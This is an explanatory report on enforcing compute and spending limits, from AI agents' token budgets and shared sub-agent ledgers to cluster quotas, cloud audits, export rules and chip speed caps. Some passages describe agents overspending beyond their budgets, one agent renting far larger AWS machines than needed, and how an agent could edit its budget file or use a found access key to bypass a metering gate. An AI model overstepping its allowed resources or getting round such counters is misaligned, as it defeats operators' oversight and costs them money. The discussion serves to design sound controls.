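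With Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a developer sets a token budget for a task, and Anthropic's server inserts a running count of the tokens left into the conversation. The count is meant to help the model pace itself and finish with a usable summary instead of stopping halfway through an action. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap" and warns that Claude may exceed it when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than completing it.

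Anthropic's worked example is a security audit of some code, with a budget of 100,000 tokens and three requests:

| Request | Input sent | New tool results | Tokens generated | Counted | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 20 | – | 5,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | about 7,800 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | about 13,000 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 7,200 | 81,000 |
| Total | about 20,820 | 4,000 | 15,000 | 19,000 | |

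A task budget is a poor substitute for a money limit because its countdown leaves out the history that the program resends, which the customer still pays for. The countdown includes each piece of text once, when the model generates it or first receives it as a tool result. Here the customer pays for about 20,820 input tokens, some at the lower cache price, plus 15,000 output tokens. The gap between the countdown and the bill widens on longer tasks, because the counted tokens grow in proportion to the number of requests while the resent history grows with its square.

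The budget covers everything the model does in response to one user message. Tool results continue the same budget, but a new user message without them starts a fresh one, even if it only says "Continue." A program that sends this message whenever the agent stops can keep the agent running indefinitely. For now, any earlier history that remains in the conversation counts against the new budget, so the agent has less than the full amount left to use.

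The countdown can also restart by accident. If the developer's own software replaces a long history with a summary, Anthropic's server has no record of what the removed messages used, so the countdown returns to the full amount unless the software sends the remaining budget.

### How closely models keep to a stated budget

In an early test of token budgets written into the prompt, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to think for a given number of tokens, in one version to within 100 tokens either way. The average length of the model's responses did not follow the requested number.

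Newer models running as agents also overrun their budgets. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents built on ten models a budget of 5 million tokens and ten hours to process millions of items, far too many to send to the model one by one. The agents could check their remaining tokens at any time and were told that the software would end the run at the limit. Even so, 21 of the 60 runs hit the token limit, and eight of those had not delivered the required output file.

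In one of the failed runs, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol reasoned that it should monitor the budget. It then launched a script that sent thousands of samples to the model one after another, and the budget soon ran out. A countdown would probably not have helped, because the script could keep spending without GPT 5.6 Sol deciding to take another step.

Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 runs with the cutoff disabled. On a test of detecting AI-written text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Claude Opus 5's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.929, so the hard limit had stopped some work that was worth finishing. Other agents did badly with plenty of budget left. One mistook a 49-line preview for the whole file and quit with about 4.95 million tokens unused.

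Poor forecasting may explain some of the overruns. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working without a limit, then replayed each run and asked the same model at every step how much more it would need. In all 20 combinations of five models and four settings, the models underestimated more often than they overestimated. On failed runs, the models still tended to judge the task feasible after 60% of the budget was gone.

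A model's forecast can still be useful to software that can stop the run. Lin and colleagues found that ending a run as soon as the model labeled the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

None of these experiments tested Anthropic's countdown, which may work better than a number in a prompt or a tool that the agent has to remember to check. But based on their results, an enforcer has no reason to assume that an agent will stay within a stated budget.

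### Cutting off a single response

The `max_tokens` setting limits how many tokens a model can generate in one response. The server stops generation at that number, even mid-sentence, so the limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

If a token cap is too low, a model can use all its tokens on reasoning and never reach an answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode on and a 256-token cap. Every response hit the cap while the model was still reasoning, so the average length of the final answer was zero.

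A high cap leaves room for overspending. Anthropic's sample code combines a task budget of 64,000 tokens with a `max_tokens` of 128,000, so a single response could reach twice the budget before the server cut it off. `max_tokens` also doesn't limit the number of responses. A hundred 128,000-token responses would total 12.8 million tokens, or $320 at the $25 per million assumed earlier.

Many agent frameworks also limit the number of steps. The step limit multiplied by `max_tokens` caps total output, but the cost of input still depends on the conversation's length. Khan tested step limits as substitutes for a money cap of about half a cent and recorded overshoot of up to 1,395% of the cap. A developer who sets a step limit by guessing the cost of a typical step could overshoot a larger budget in the same way.

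### Stopping the agent between steps

An enforced budget adds up the cost of the whole session and blocks the next step once the total reaches the limit. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates one on Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent's loop. Avilla asked an agent for a market report and capped the session at $0.10. The agent made 11 tool calls, mostly web searches, and the session paused at $0.12.

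The session exceeded the cap because Anthropic checks the total between requests and lets a request that passes the cap finish. The extra two cents were 20% of this cap, but the overshoot depends on the size of the request, so it would be negligible on a $50 cap. If several sub-agents are working at once, each may have a request in progress, and the overshoot grows as it does for account caps.

When the session paused, the agent hadn't written any of the report, but its files and conversation were intact. Avilla raised the cap to $5.00, and the agent continued from the same point and finished at $1.83. A developer can attach a budget only when creating a session, but can later raise it, lower it to any amount above what the session has already spent, or remove it permanently.

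Some companies deliberately let more work past the limit. In *On-demand usage limit is not respected*, an April 2026 thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a customer with a $40 limit had used $47.29. Cursor replied that it lets an agent finish its current turn, including the remaining tool calls, because stopping in the middle of a complex code merge would be painful. It refunded the $7.29, which kept the customer's bill within the limit, but the computation had still taken place, so the refund would not help an enforcer who wanted to limit compute.

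TokenOps, Microsoft's open-source software for controlling agent costs, has a stricter check. It can shorten or refuse any request whose maximum cost doesn't fit in the remaining budget. At about 80% of the budget, it also switches to a cheaper model and prompts the agent to answer from the information it already has. In Microsoft's 27 trials, 26 runs finished within the cap, compared with 18 without controls, and the average cost fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents.

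By default, though, TokenOps reads a local copy of the total and updates the shared record after each request. A strict check requires an extra network round trip for every request.

### Sharing a budget among sub-agents

An agent can hand parts of a task to other agents. If each of N sub-agents gets its own copy of a budget B, together they can spend N × B. For example, 20 sub-agents with a $5 limit each can spend $100 in total, or more if any of them overshoot their limits.

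While building TokenOps, Microsoft ran a research agent and a summarising agent as separate programs that were meant to share a $2 limit. Each program kept its own count, so together they could spend $4. The software passed every test despite this bug, which Microsoft fixed by moving the count to one shared ledger.

Making each agent check itself more carefully wouldn't have helped. In the simplest case in *Global Coherence* (2026), two agents share a budget of 10. Each sees that 6 is within budget, and together they spend 12. Each agent's check is correct given the information it has. To prevent the overspending, a shared ledger can check the combined total before approving any spending, or the enforcer can divide the budget into shares that add up to 10. Dividing the budget avoids the need for a shared ledger, but one agent can't use what another leaves unspent.

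The software company Docker describes shared budgets for its agent tool in *Budget*. A developer names a budget, and every agent that lists that name draws on the same amount. Docker chose this design because, with separate allowances, an agent could get more money by creating more sub-agents. Developers who want separate budgets can use different names. An agent can also list several budgets, and the run stops when any one of them runs out. Anthropic's session budget likewise counts the spending of every sub-agent toward one total.

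*Agent Contracts* (2026) tests the other remedy. A controller divided a token budget among a researcher, an analyser and a reporter, and over 50 trials the shares never added up to more than the total. But in one trial, an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it. Total use can therefore exceed the budget even when the shares add up correctly. If each of N agents can use up to c tokens past its share before being halted, the ceiling on their combined use is B + N × c, where B is the total budget.

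### What the budget counts

Docker offers limits on dollars, tokens and time, and checks them between turns. A turn that has already started can finish, even if a slow tool call runs well past the time limit.

The dollar ceiling covers only models with a price listed in Docker's software. A model on a company's own server usually has no listed price, so it adds nothing to the total, and a $0.50 limit would never stop it. Docker displays a warning and lets the developer enter a price by hand. Anthropic's session budget is safer because the session can't be created if any model it could use lacks a public price.

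Docker's time limit adds up the time that agents spend working, so a session doesn't expire while its user is away. That makes sense for limiting work, but it doesn't set a deadline, so an agent with a ten-minute limit could still be active the next day if its user kept leaving and coming back. Docker's limits reset only when someone starts a new session, while Anthropic's task budget resets when the user sends another message.

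A token budget doesn't limit what an agent spends on other services. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a May 2026 case in which an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and asked it to scan a hobbyist computer network. The agent chose five large machines with 48 virtual processors each, then repeated the setup several times. The operator found out a day later from a card charge of $6,531.30, which AWS eventually reduced to $1,894. By community estimates, a $5-a-month server could have done the job. A token budget would have counted only the text the agent generated to order the machines. The operator needed a rule in the cloud account against renting large machines.

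### Runaway bills

Agents can run up large bills without an attacker or an obvious fault. On 24 May 2026, a developer found on a usage page that a group of agents had consumed 262 million input tokens in a day. *400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight*, by nerudek_vibecoder, reports that one agent kept sending the same welcome message to another whose connection was unstable. Each message started a new session, which loaded tens of thousands of tokens of instructions before doing anything. By the next morning, the total was about 400 million tokens over 5,080 requests.

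Every session had stayed within its own token limit, and the loop was too slow to trigger the rate limit. Killing the program didn't end the loop, because the operating system restarted the program automatically. The bill was only $22.97 because the developer was using DeepSeek, a cheap provider, but the post estimates that the same tokens would have cost about $1,245 with Claude Sonnet. A session budget can't stop a fault that keeps opening sessions. Stopping it requires a limit on the account or on the number of sessions a program can start.

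Other runaway agents spend too quickly for an account cap to stop them in time. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. An accounting agent kept trying to repair a corrupted record, making more than 15,000 calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. At that rate of over $830 a minute, the agent would have spent more than $8,300 beyond a cap with a ten-minute reporting delay. If the budget had been checked against an up-to-date total before each call, the agent would have exceeded it by about one call, or $3.33 on average.

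Khan collected 63 confirmed overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. Repeated retries were the most common cause in the full catalogue, which also includes missing features and requests. The largest loss was about $2,150. Another user lost $235 in four days because a fault made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keep summarising its own history. Khan searched for failures, so the catalogue shows that they recur across projects but not how often they happen.

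### Keeping the counter out of the agent's reach

Many agents can run commands and edit files. If an agent can edit the file that stores its budget or running total, it can raise the limit or reset the count. Even without malicious intent, an agent told to fix whatever is blocking its task might treat the budget as another fault. With Docker's tool, for example, raising a budget means editing the configuration file, so that file should be kept where the agent can't write to it.

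TokenOps keeps the decision to stop outside the model because, as Microsoft puts it, "you don't want the thing being governed deciding whether to stop itself". But its check wraps the agent's requests and counts only those that pass through it, so an agent that finds the provider's access key could write a short script that calls the model directly without being counted.

The counter and the gate therefore need to run in a separate service, under an account or on a machine that the agent can't control, and that service should hold the only copy of the access key. Because the agent never handles the key, it has to send every request through the service, which meets Anderson's requirement that the check always run.

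Anthropic's session budget keeps the count on Anthropic's servers, but the developer's access key can raise the cap or open another session, so the agent must not be able to read that key. Avilla suggests notifying a supervisor program when a session reaches its cap, so that the program can decide whether to allow more. If the supervisor is another AI agent, it can change the first agent's limit, so it needs a budget of its own that it can't raise.

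## Limiting compute in software on owned and rented machines

Moving an agent's budget to a separate service protects the budget from the agent, but someone still administers the machine that runs the service. Administrators have used software to limit each person's use of shared computers for decades, and these limits work well against people who log in to run their own programs. An owner with root access can remove such limits, but a cloud provider can set limits that its customers can't remove.

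### Five limits on one cluster

Suppose a university department owns 64 H100s. It trains models on most of them, using Slurm to queue jobs and assign them to machines. It runs finished models on the rest, using Kubernetes to start and supervise programs packaged in "containers". The administrator has set five limits.

| Tool | Limit | What happens to a user at the limit | How the administrator lifts it |
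|---|---|---|---|
| Linux control groups | 400 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 | The program pauses until the next 100 milliseconds begin | Write `max` to the group's `cpu.max` file |
| Slurm | 60,000 GPU-minutes for the vision group | Slurm stops the group's jobs and holds new ones in the queue | `sacctmgr modify account vision set GrpTRESMins=gres/gpu=-1` |
| Kubernetes | 8 chips at a time for the chatbot team | Kubernetes refuses to create a container that needs a ninth | `kubectl delete resourcequota gpu-quota -n chatbot` |
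| Nvidia's driver | 350 watts per chip | The chip slows down to stay within the limit | `nvidia-smi -pl 700` |
| GPU partitions | One of seven slices of a chip per student | The student's program can use only that slice | Remove the partitions once the chip is idle |

An ordinary user who tries any of these commands gets an error. The administrator needs one line for each of the first four and doesn't have to restart anything.

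The numbers also limit different things, and none of them is a number of FLOP. A control group is a set of programs that Linux manages together. This control group can use 400 milliseconds of CPU time in every 100 milliseconds because several CPUs run at once, so its limit is equivalent to four CPUs working full time. The limit doesn't cover GPUs, which do their arithmetic separately. A training program may need only one or two CPUs to keep a GPU busy, so the vision group could stay within this limit and run several H100s at full speed.

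Control groups can also block a program from using a particular GPU. Slurm uses this to keep each job on the GPUs assigned to it, but only if the administrator turns the option on. Otherwise Slurm only gives the job a list of GPUs to use, and a user can write a program that uses other GPUs.

Slurm's limit is the only one of the five on total use. The 60,000 GPU-minutes are 1,000 chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP at 40% utilisation. By default, however, Slurm gradually forgets old use, halving its weight every seven days. If the limit is L, the most a group can use in T days is

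use in T ≤ L × (1 + 0.099 × T)

where 0.099 is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by seven. This has the same form as the bound for a token bucket. Over a year, the vision group could use about 37,000 chip-hours on a limit of 1,000. An administrator who wants a fixed total has to turn the decay off and choose a date for the count to reset. Slurm also has a "safe" mode, which starts a job only if the job's full requested time fits in what remains. It works like the money reservations that prevent overshoot on a spend cap.

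The Kubernetes quota limits how many chips a team holds at once, but not its total chip-hours. A team with a quota of eight chips can run all eight for a 30-day month, using 5,760 chip-hours, and do the same the next month. Kubernetes checks the quota only when it creates a container, so if the administrator lowers the quota from eight chips to four, programs that are already running keep all eight.

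A power cap is a poor way to limit computation. A chip saves power by lowering its clock speed and voltage together, so halving the power usually reduces speed by much less than half. The driver can also lock the clock speed, which comes closer to a limit in FLOP/s because peak FLOP/s is proportional to clock speed. Like a power cap, the lock takes one command to set and one to undo.

### The administrator's other way round

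An administrator with root access can exceed these limits without changing any settings, by logging in to a machine and starting a training program outside Slurm and Kubernetes. Neither tool records the program, so an outsider who later reads their records will find every group within its limit. The administrator can also edit the records, since Slurm keeps its totals in an ordinary database.

An organisation can make it harder for its own staff to get around software compute limits. It can require two people to approve a change, send a copy of every log to a separate team, or have a central tool restore the approved settings every half hour. These controls constrain only individual administrators, because whoever runs the organisation can order the controls switched off.

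None of these limits passes Anderson's first test, so a regulator who accepts a Slurm configuration as evidence of a compute limit is relying on the owner's word. That may be enough when the owner is a university department with no reason to lie.

### Models with downloadable weights

Rate limits and spend caps work because every request passes through the vendor's servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model with free software. Requests then pass only between the owner's own programs, so the developer cannot count them.

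A weights file contains only data, with no program that could count or refuse requests. The developer could supply a rate limiter with the weights, but the owner could delete it, as the hospital's administrator could in the earlier example, and others could publish copies of the weights without it.

The remaining limit is the capacity of the hardware. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s could process about 2 billion tokens a day with a dense model of 70 billion parameters. A server that mostly generates text would process fewer, because generating text uses the chips less efficiently than processing input. The owner doesn't pay per token, so a budget in dollars can only limit spending on electricity and the machine itself.

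A developer can still write a numerical limit into the licence. Meta's licences for its Llama models, for example, require a company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. But a licence does not measure or block use, so Meta would have to learn that a company had passed the limit and then take legal action. The limit is also on users rather than compute, and some users may generate much more text than others.

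### What a cloud quota limits

Cloud providers usually enforce limits on rented machines with a hypervisor, the software that runs each customer's virtual machine. A customer assigned eight GPUs, for example, can't attach a ninth, but can often change the driver's power cap.

Some providers also rent out whole machines without a hypervisor. The customer then controls all the ordinary software. The provider still controls the network and the power, and can take the machine back.

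Providers set quotas on how much a customer can rent at once. AWS measures its quota for H100 machines in virtual processors. A machine with eight H100s has 192 virtual processors, so a quota of 1,920 allows ten machines, or 80 chips. The customer can request a higher quota, but the provider must approve it. AWS applies these quotas separately in each region, so a customer with the same quota in five regions can run five times as many machines.

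A quota therefore limits how fast the customer can compute, and the customer can't override it as the department could its own Kubernetes quota. However, it doesn't limit the total amount of compute. Eighty H100s running all year at 40% utilisation perform about 10^24 FLOP, the amount at which the strictest of the proposed treaties would ban a training run. A spend cap might stop the customer sooner, but it limits dollars rather than FLOP and, like Google Cloud's, may not stop charges for machines that are already running.

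### Adding up what a customer used

To limit or report a total in FLOP, the provider has to calculate it for each customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) multiplies peak speed, utilisation, active seconds and number of chips, the same four factors as in the European Commission's formula. The total covers everything a customer ran, whether or not it was training.

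Take a customer that rents 512 H100s for 60 days to train a model, and another 64 for a full half-year to run a chatbot:

| Use | Chips | Days | Chip-hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 512 | 60 | 737,280 | 40% | 1.06 × 10^24 |
| Chatbot | 64 | 182 | 279,552 | 10% | 0.10 × 10^24 |
| Total | | | 1,016,832 | | 1.16 × 10^24 |

The provider already knows three of the four factors: which chips it assigned, how many and for how long. The customer can't alter the provider's records of these from inside a virtual machine. Utilisation is harder to verify because, on many rented machines, the driver that reports how busy a chip is runs inside the customer's virtual machine, where the customer has root access.

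A provider that can't measure utilisation can assume a standard figure or, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, infer it from power use. If the provider in this example assumed 40% for all the billed hours, the total would come to 1.46 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter more than the customer performed. The provider would then wrongly conclude that the customer had exceeded a cap of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For a customer that ran its chips at 60%, the same assumption would instead leave a third of the computation out of the total.

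If the provider assumed 100% utilisation, which is the safe assumption for a strict ceiling, it would count 3.66 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the actual figure.

### Audits of cloud providers

Avellar and Grunewald would use the calculation in audits for the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that administers export controls. BIS might let a foreign cloud company buy American chips on condition that it supplied no more than a set number of FLOP to any customer outside the United States. The audit would check whether the company had stayed within that limit.

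Avellar and Grunewald propose four steps:

1. The provider collects its records of which chips it assigned to whom, its billing or usage records, and any readings of utilisation or power. It links them to an identifier for each customer.
2. It calculates each customer's FLOP with the formula.
3. It adds up the customer's jobs and checks them against the chip-hours on the bill.
4. Twice a year, it sends the totals and supporting records to BIS or an accredited auditor.

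BIS could make the audits less intrusive by restricting them to customers who use more than a set number of chip-hours per quarter and are in places with a high risk of forbidden uses. Avellar and Grunewald think such methods could be running in about a year, although no system for accrediting the auditors exists yet. They rate the audits "medium" for effectiveness, meaning that a sophisticated party would have ways around them.

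The reporting interval allows a much larger overshoot than a spend cap does. A customer with 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP in half a year. The customer could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 in the first month and finish the run well before the report was due. The audit would find the excess afterwards, and BIS could then investigate and penalise the provider, but the procedure would not stop the computation.

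Providers could count chip-hours more often than they report them. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which a provider tracks each customer's chip-hours as they accumulate and sets warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold. The provider doesn't need access to the customer's data or code to do this. Its software could also use the running count to refuse further rentals, which would enforce a limit as well as audit usage. The limit would be in chip-hours, so the provider would still have to estimate utilisation.

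The audit's other serious weakness is that the provider supplies the evidence. Comparing usage records with bills will catch mistakes, but a dishonest provider writes both and can make them match. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods depend to some degree on trusting the exporter or chip owner, who could falsify documents. They argue that several imperfect checks together can still make evasion expensive. Their argument seems reasonable for a commercial firm that wants to stay in business, but much less so for a firm that a government set up to evade the rules.

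### Splitting the work

If each provider sets a limit of L, a customer with accounts at k providers can use k × L. A customer who also uses m company names at each provider can use k × m × L.

Splitting work across clouds weakens a limit on total use more than it weakens a limit on one large training run. A company that wants to run a finished model, or to generate training data with one, can divide the job among ten clouds with almost no loss because each machine can work alone. A single training run is harder to divide because the chips have to exchange results throughout, and connections between clouds are much slower than those inside one data centre.

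As a remedy, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform through which cloud providers share information about their customers, much as banks do to detect fraud. Most large providers would have to take part, and even then they could add up compute use only across accounts that they could trace to the same owner.

In the identity checks Ansari describes, a provider would verify who ultimately owns the customer, who runs it and what it wants the computing for. Avellar and Grunewald would add searches of company filings for hidden ties to restricted organisations, and a comparison between a customer's computing and its line of business. That comparison would flag a small biology laboratory that rented thousands of chips, but not a front company that called itself an AI start-up, because its stated business would explain the demand.

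Some of the uses that worry governments most may also require less computing than any practical limit would allow. Avellar and Grunewald note that work on weapons of mass destruction may not need an exceptional amount of computing, so a customer might not have to split the work to stay under the limit.

### Providers abroad and providers with something to hide

As Ansari points out, billing records cover only rented machines, so a customer can avoid them by buying its own. It can also rent from a provider in a country that doesn't require the records.

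US export law partly covers such a provider because it still applies to American chips after they leave the country. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but arresting someone abroad requires a criminal case and extradition. Reading the company's usage records may require the cooperation of its government. BIS has more influence over providers that still want something from it. Foreign data centres that hold its "validated end user" status, for example, must already keep inventories of their chips and report twice a year.

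Sometimes the limit should bind the provider itself. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. If a compute limit had applied to those customers, Megaspeed would have been responsible for counting their use. A provider's software limits are a strong control on its customers only when the provider wants to enforce them. A provider that earns money from use above the limit is in the same position as the department that owns its own cluster.

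Inspectors who visit the building may also be deceived. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers stood in for servers that were already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

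### The US rule on remote access

Until late 2026, US export controls restricted shipments of AI chips to China but generally did not restrict remote use, so a Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced chip could rent one in a third country. BIS had advised in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to its rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register had begun to address remote use by requiring applicants for certain chip licences to list remote users in China and seven other places, including users whose parent companies were based there.

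A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence under the rule to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

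The rule treats compute as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000 and the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed and halves the bits, so the TPP stays the same. The rule therefore avoids the problem that low-precision arithmetic causes for a FLOP limit.

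However, reaching 12,000,000 TPP only triggers a licence requirement, and TPP measures speed, so the rule sets no limit on total computation. A data centre could keep 750 H100s working for Chinese companies indefinitely without reaching that figure. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP each year, just under the EU's threshold for a single model.

Counting capacity makes compliance easier to check. An auditor would need to know how many chips of each type a data centre had assigned to the customers in question, but not how busy the chips were. Identifying those customers would take more work. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's requirement for "robust due diligence", which extends to indirect ownership and control.

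The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers would have 2,100, but no data centre would be above the threshold. If the company connected them for one training run, the three centres might count as linked, but each provider would have to know about the other two. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as key issues for companies to raise in the public comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

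The rule is stricter for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where advanced chips require a licence regardless of who will use them remotely, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Johnson reports that the Commerce Secretary considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal.

The rule works mainly by controlling the supply of chips, so it has no means of blocking use inside the data centre. But a data centre that bought its chips for permitted customers still needs a licence before it provides more than the threshold to Chinese customers, even if the chips have since changed hands. Centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a provider that needs the next generation of American chips, but less so for one that already has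 all the chips it wants.

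## Fixing the speed of chips and the links between them

An owner with root access can remove a limit in ordinary software, but can't make a chip calculate faster than its circuits allow. Before selling an AI chip, the manufacturer sets how fast it can do arithmetic and how fast it can exchange data with other chips. US export rules have used these two speeds since 2022 to decide which chips Chinese companies may buy, so there is now some evidence of how well such limits work.

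### Ways to slow a chip

The table lists four ways to limit a chip's speed, starting with the hardest for an owner to undo.

| Method | What the maker does | What the owner needs for full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer units | Designs the chip with fewer arithmetic units or links | A different chip |
| Fuses | Builds the units, then permanently disables some of them | Laboratory work on the silicon |
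| Signed firmware | Puts the limit in firmware that only the maker can change | The maker's signing key, or a flaw in the chip's check |
| Driver setting | Puts the limit in software on the owner's machine | Root access |

Large chips usually have a few defects, so chipmakers routinely use fuses to disable the faulty parts and sell the rest. Nvidia's full H100 design has 144 identical processing blocks, for example, but the main server version has only 132 switched on. Chipmakers can disable working blocks in the same way to make a slower product. The limit is strongest if the chip's circuits respond to the fuse directly. If firmware reads the fuse and sets the speed, the limit is only as strong as the protection on the firmware.

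A chip with signed firmware checks the firmware's digital signature when it starts and won't run any version the maker hasn't signed. The owner can't produce a valid signature without the maker's secret key. A driver has no such protection against someone with root access, who can replace it or change its settings, as the university administrator could change the power cap.

Nobody can later adjust a speed limit set by a fuse, so if a regulator lowers the permitted speed, chips already sold keep running at the old one. If the limit is in firmware, the maker could issue an update to lower it, but the chips' owners would have little reason to install the update.

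### Graphics cards and mainframes

In 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many of Nvidia's gaming cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia gave new cards a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed without slowing games. By May 2022, miners were running the limited cards at full speed.

IBM has had much more success with limits on mainframes, the large computers that banks and airlines use to process transactions. It ships many of them with more processors than the customer has paid for, and also sells processors at reduced speeds. When a customer orders more capacity, IBM turns it on through the machine's internal code without installing new parts.

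Both companies relied partly on firmware, so the different results probably have more to do with the owners' circumstances. Miners owned their cards outright and earned more every day at full speed. A bank depends on IBM for repairs and software, has signed a contract, and can pay for more capacity. A company that can't lawfully buy a faster chip is more like the miner, because it has no legitimate way to get the extra speed.

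### The A800 and H800

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, October 2022) set the first US limits on AI chip speed. A chip needed a licence for export to China if its arithmetic speed times bit length, now called total processing performance (TPP), passed 4,800 and its links to other chips also passed 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both thresholds. Because the rule applied only to chips that exceeded both, Nvidia could keep the arithmetic at full speed and slow the links. It did this in the A800 and H800, two models for the Chinese market. A third model, the H20, came after a later change in the rules.

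| Chip | Speed on 16-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second | TPP | Link speed within a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s |

The link speeds are two-way totals for NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips in the same machine. An H100 has 18 NVLink links at 50 GB/s each, so the H800's 400 GB/s equals eight of them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H800 is also slower than the H100 at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for training language models.

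The slower links were meant to make the chips less useful for large training runs. When a model is too big for one chip, the chips have to exchange intermediate results throughout training, and a chip waiting for data does no arithmetic. But how much slow links delay training depends on how much data the software sends and whether the chips can do other work during the transfer, and the operator can change both.

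### How DeepSeek trained on slower links

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. It rated V3 as comparable to leading closed models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. These figures exclude earlier research and experiments.

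V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its parts, called experts, on each token, using 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. This saves arithmetic but creates a lot of traffic between chips, because the experts a token needs may be on different ones. In DeepSeek's cluster, communication took about as long as computation. If the chips had done one and then the other, they would have spent roughly half their time waiting.

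DeepSeek's main remedy was software that splits the training data into small batches and schedules them so that the chips calculate with one batch while exchanging data for another. DeepSeek reports that nearly all communication took place during calculation.

DeepSeek also reduced the traffic between machines. Each token goes to eight of 256 experts, which DeepSeek spread over eight machines of eight chips each. In the worst case, a token's data would cross the network between machines eight times. DeepSeek changed the model's selection rule so that each token uses experts on at most four machines. The data crosses the slower network once for each machine, and NVLink then distributes it among the chips inside. DeepSeek also halved the volume of this data by sending it as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

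Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek explain that the company avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits the arithmetic of a single layer among several chips. The chips then have to combine their results before the next layer can start. DeepSeek considered this too inefficient for training on the H800's reduced-speed links, and managed without it by using memory more carefully.

Because of these changes, up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks handled communication during training instead of the model's arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues recommend that future chips have separate circuits for communication.

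The published figures give a rough estimate of how fast the chips ran. Zhao and colleagues estimate that V3 needs about 250 billion operations per training token. For the 14.8 trillion tokens in the main run, that is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing by the run's 2.664 million chip-hours gives about 3.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, or 39% of the peak for 16-bit arithmetic, close to the 40% utilisation assumed for an H100 in earlier examples.

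The comparison somewhat overstates utilisation because V3 did most of its heavy arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. Measured against that peak, utilisation was about 20%. We cannot tell how much of the shortfall came from the slower links without the same run on H100s.

DeepSeek does not seem to have bypassed the speed limit. Its engineers had good reason to want faster links and were skilled enough to write some of their communication code in low-level chip instructions. Yet Zhao and colleagues report an NVLink speed of 200 GB/s in each direction, of which about 160 GB/s was usable. DeepSeek redesigned its software around the limit and still trained a leading model.

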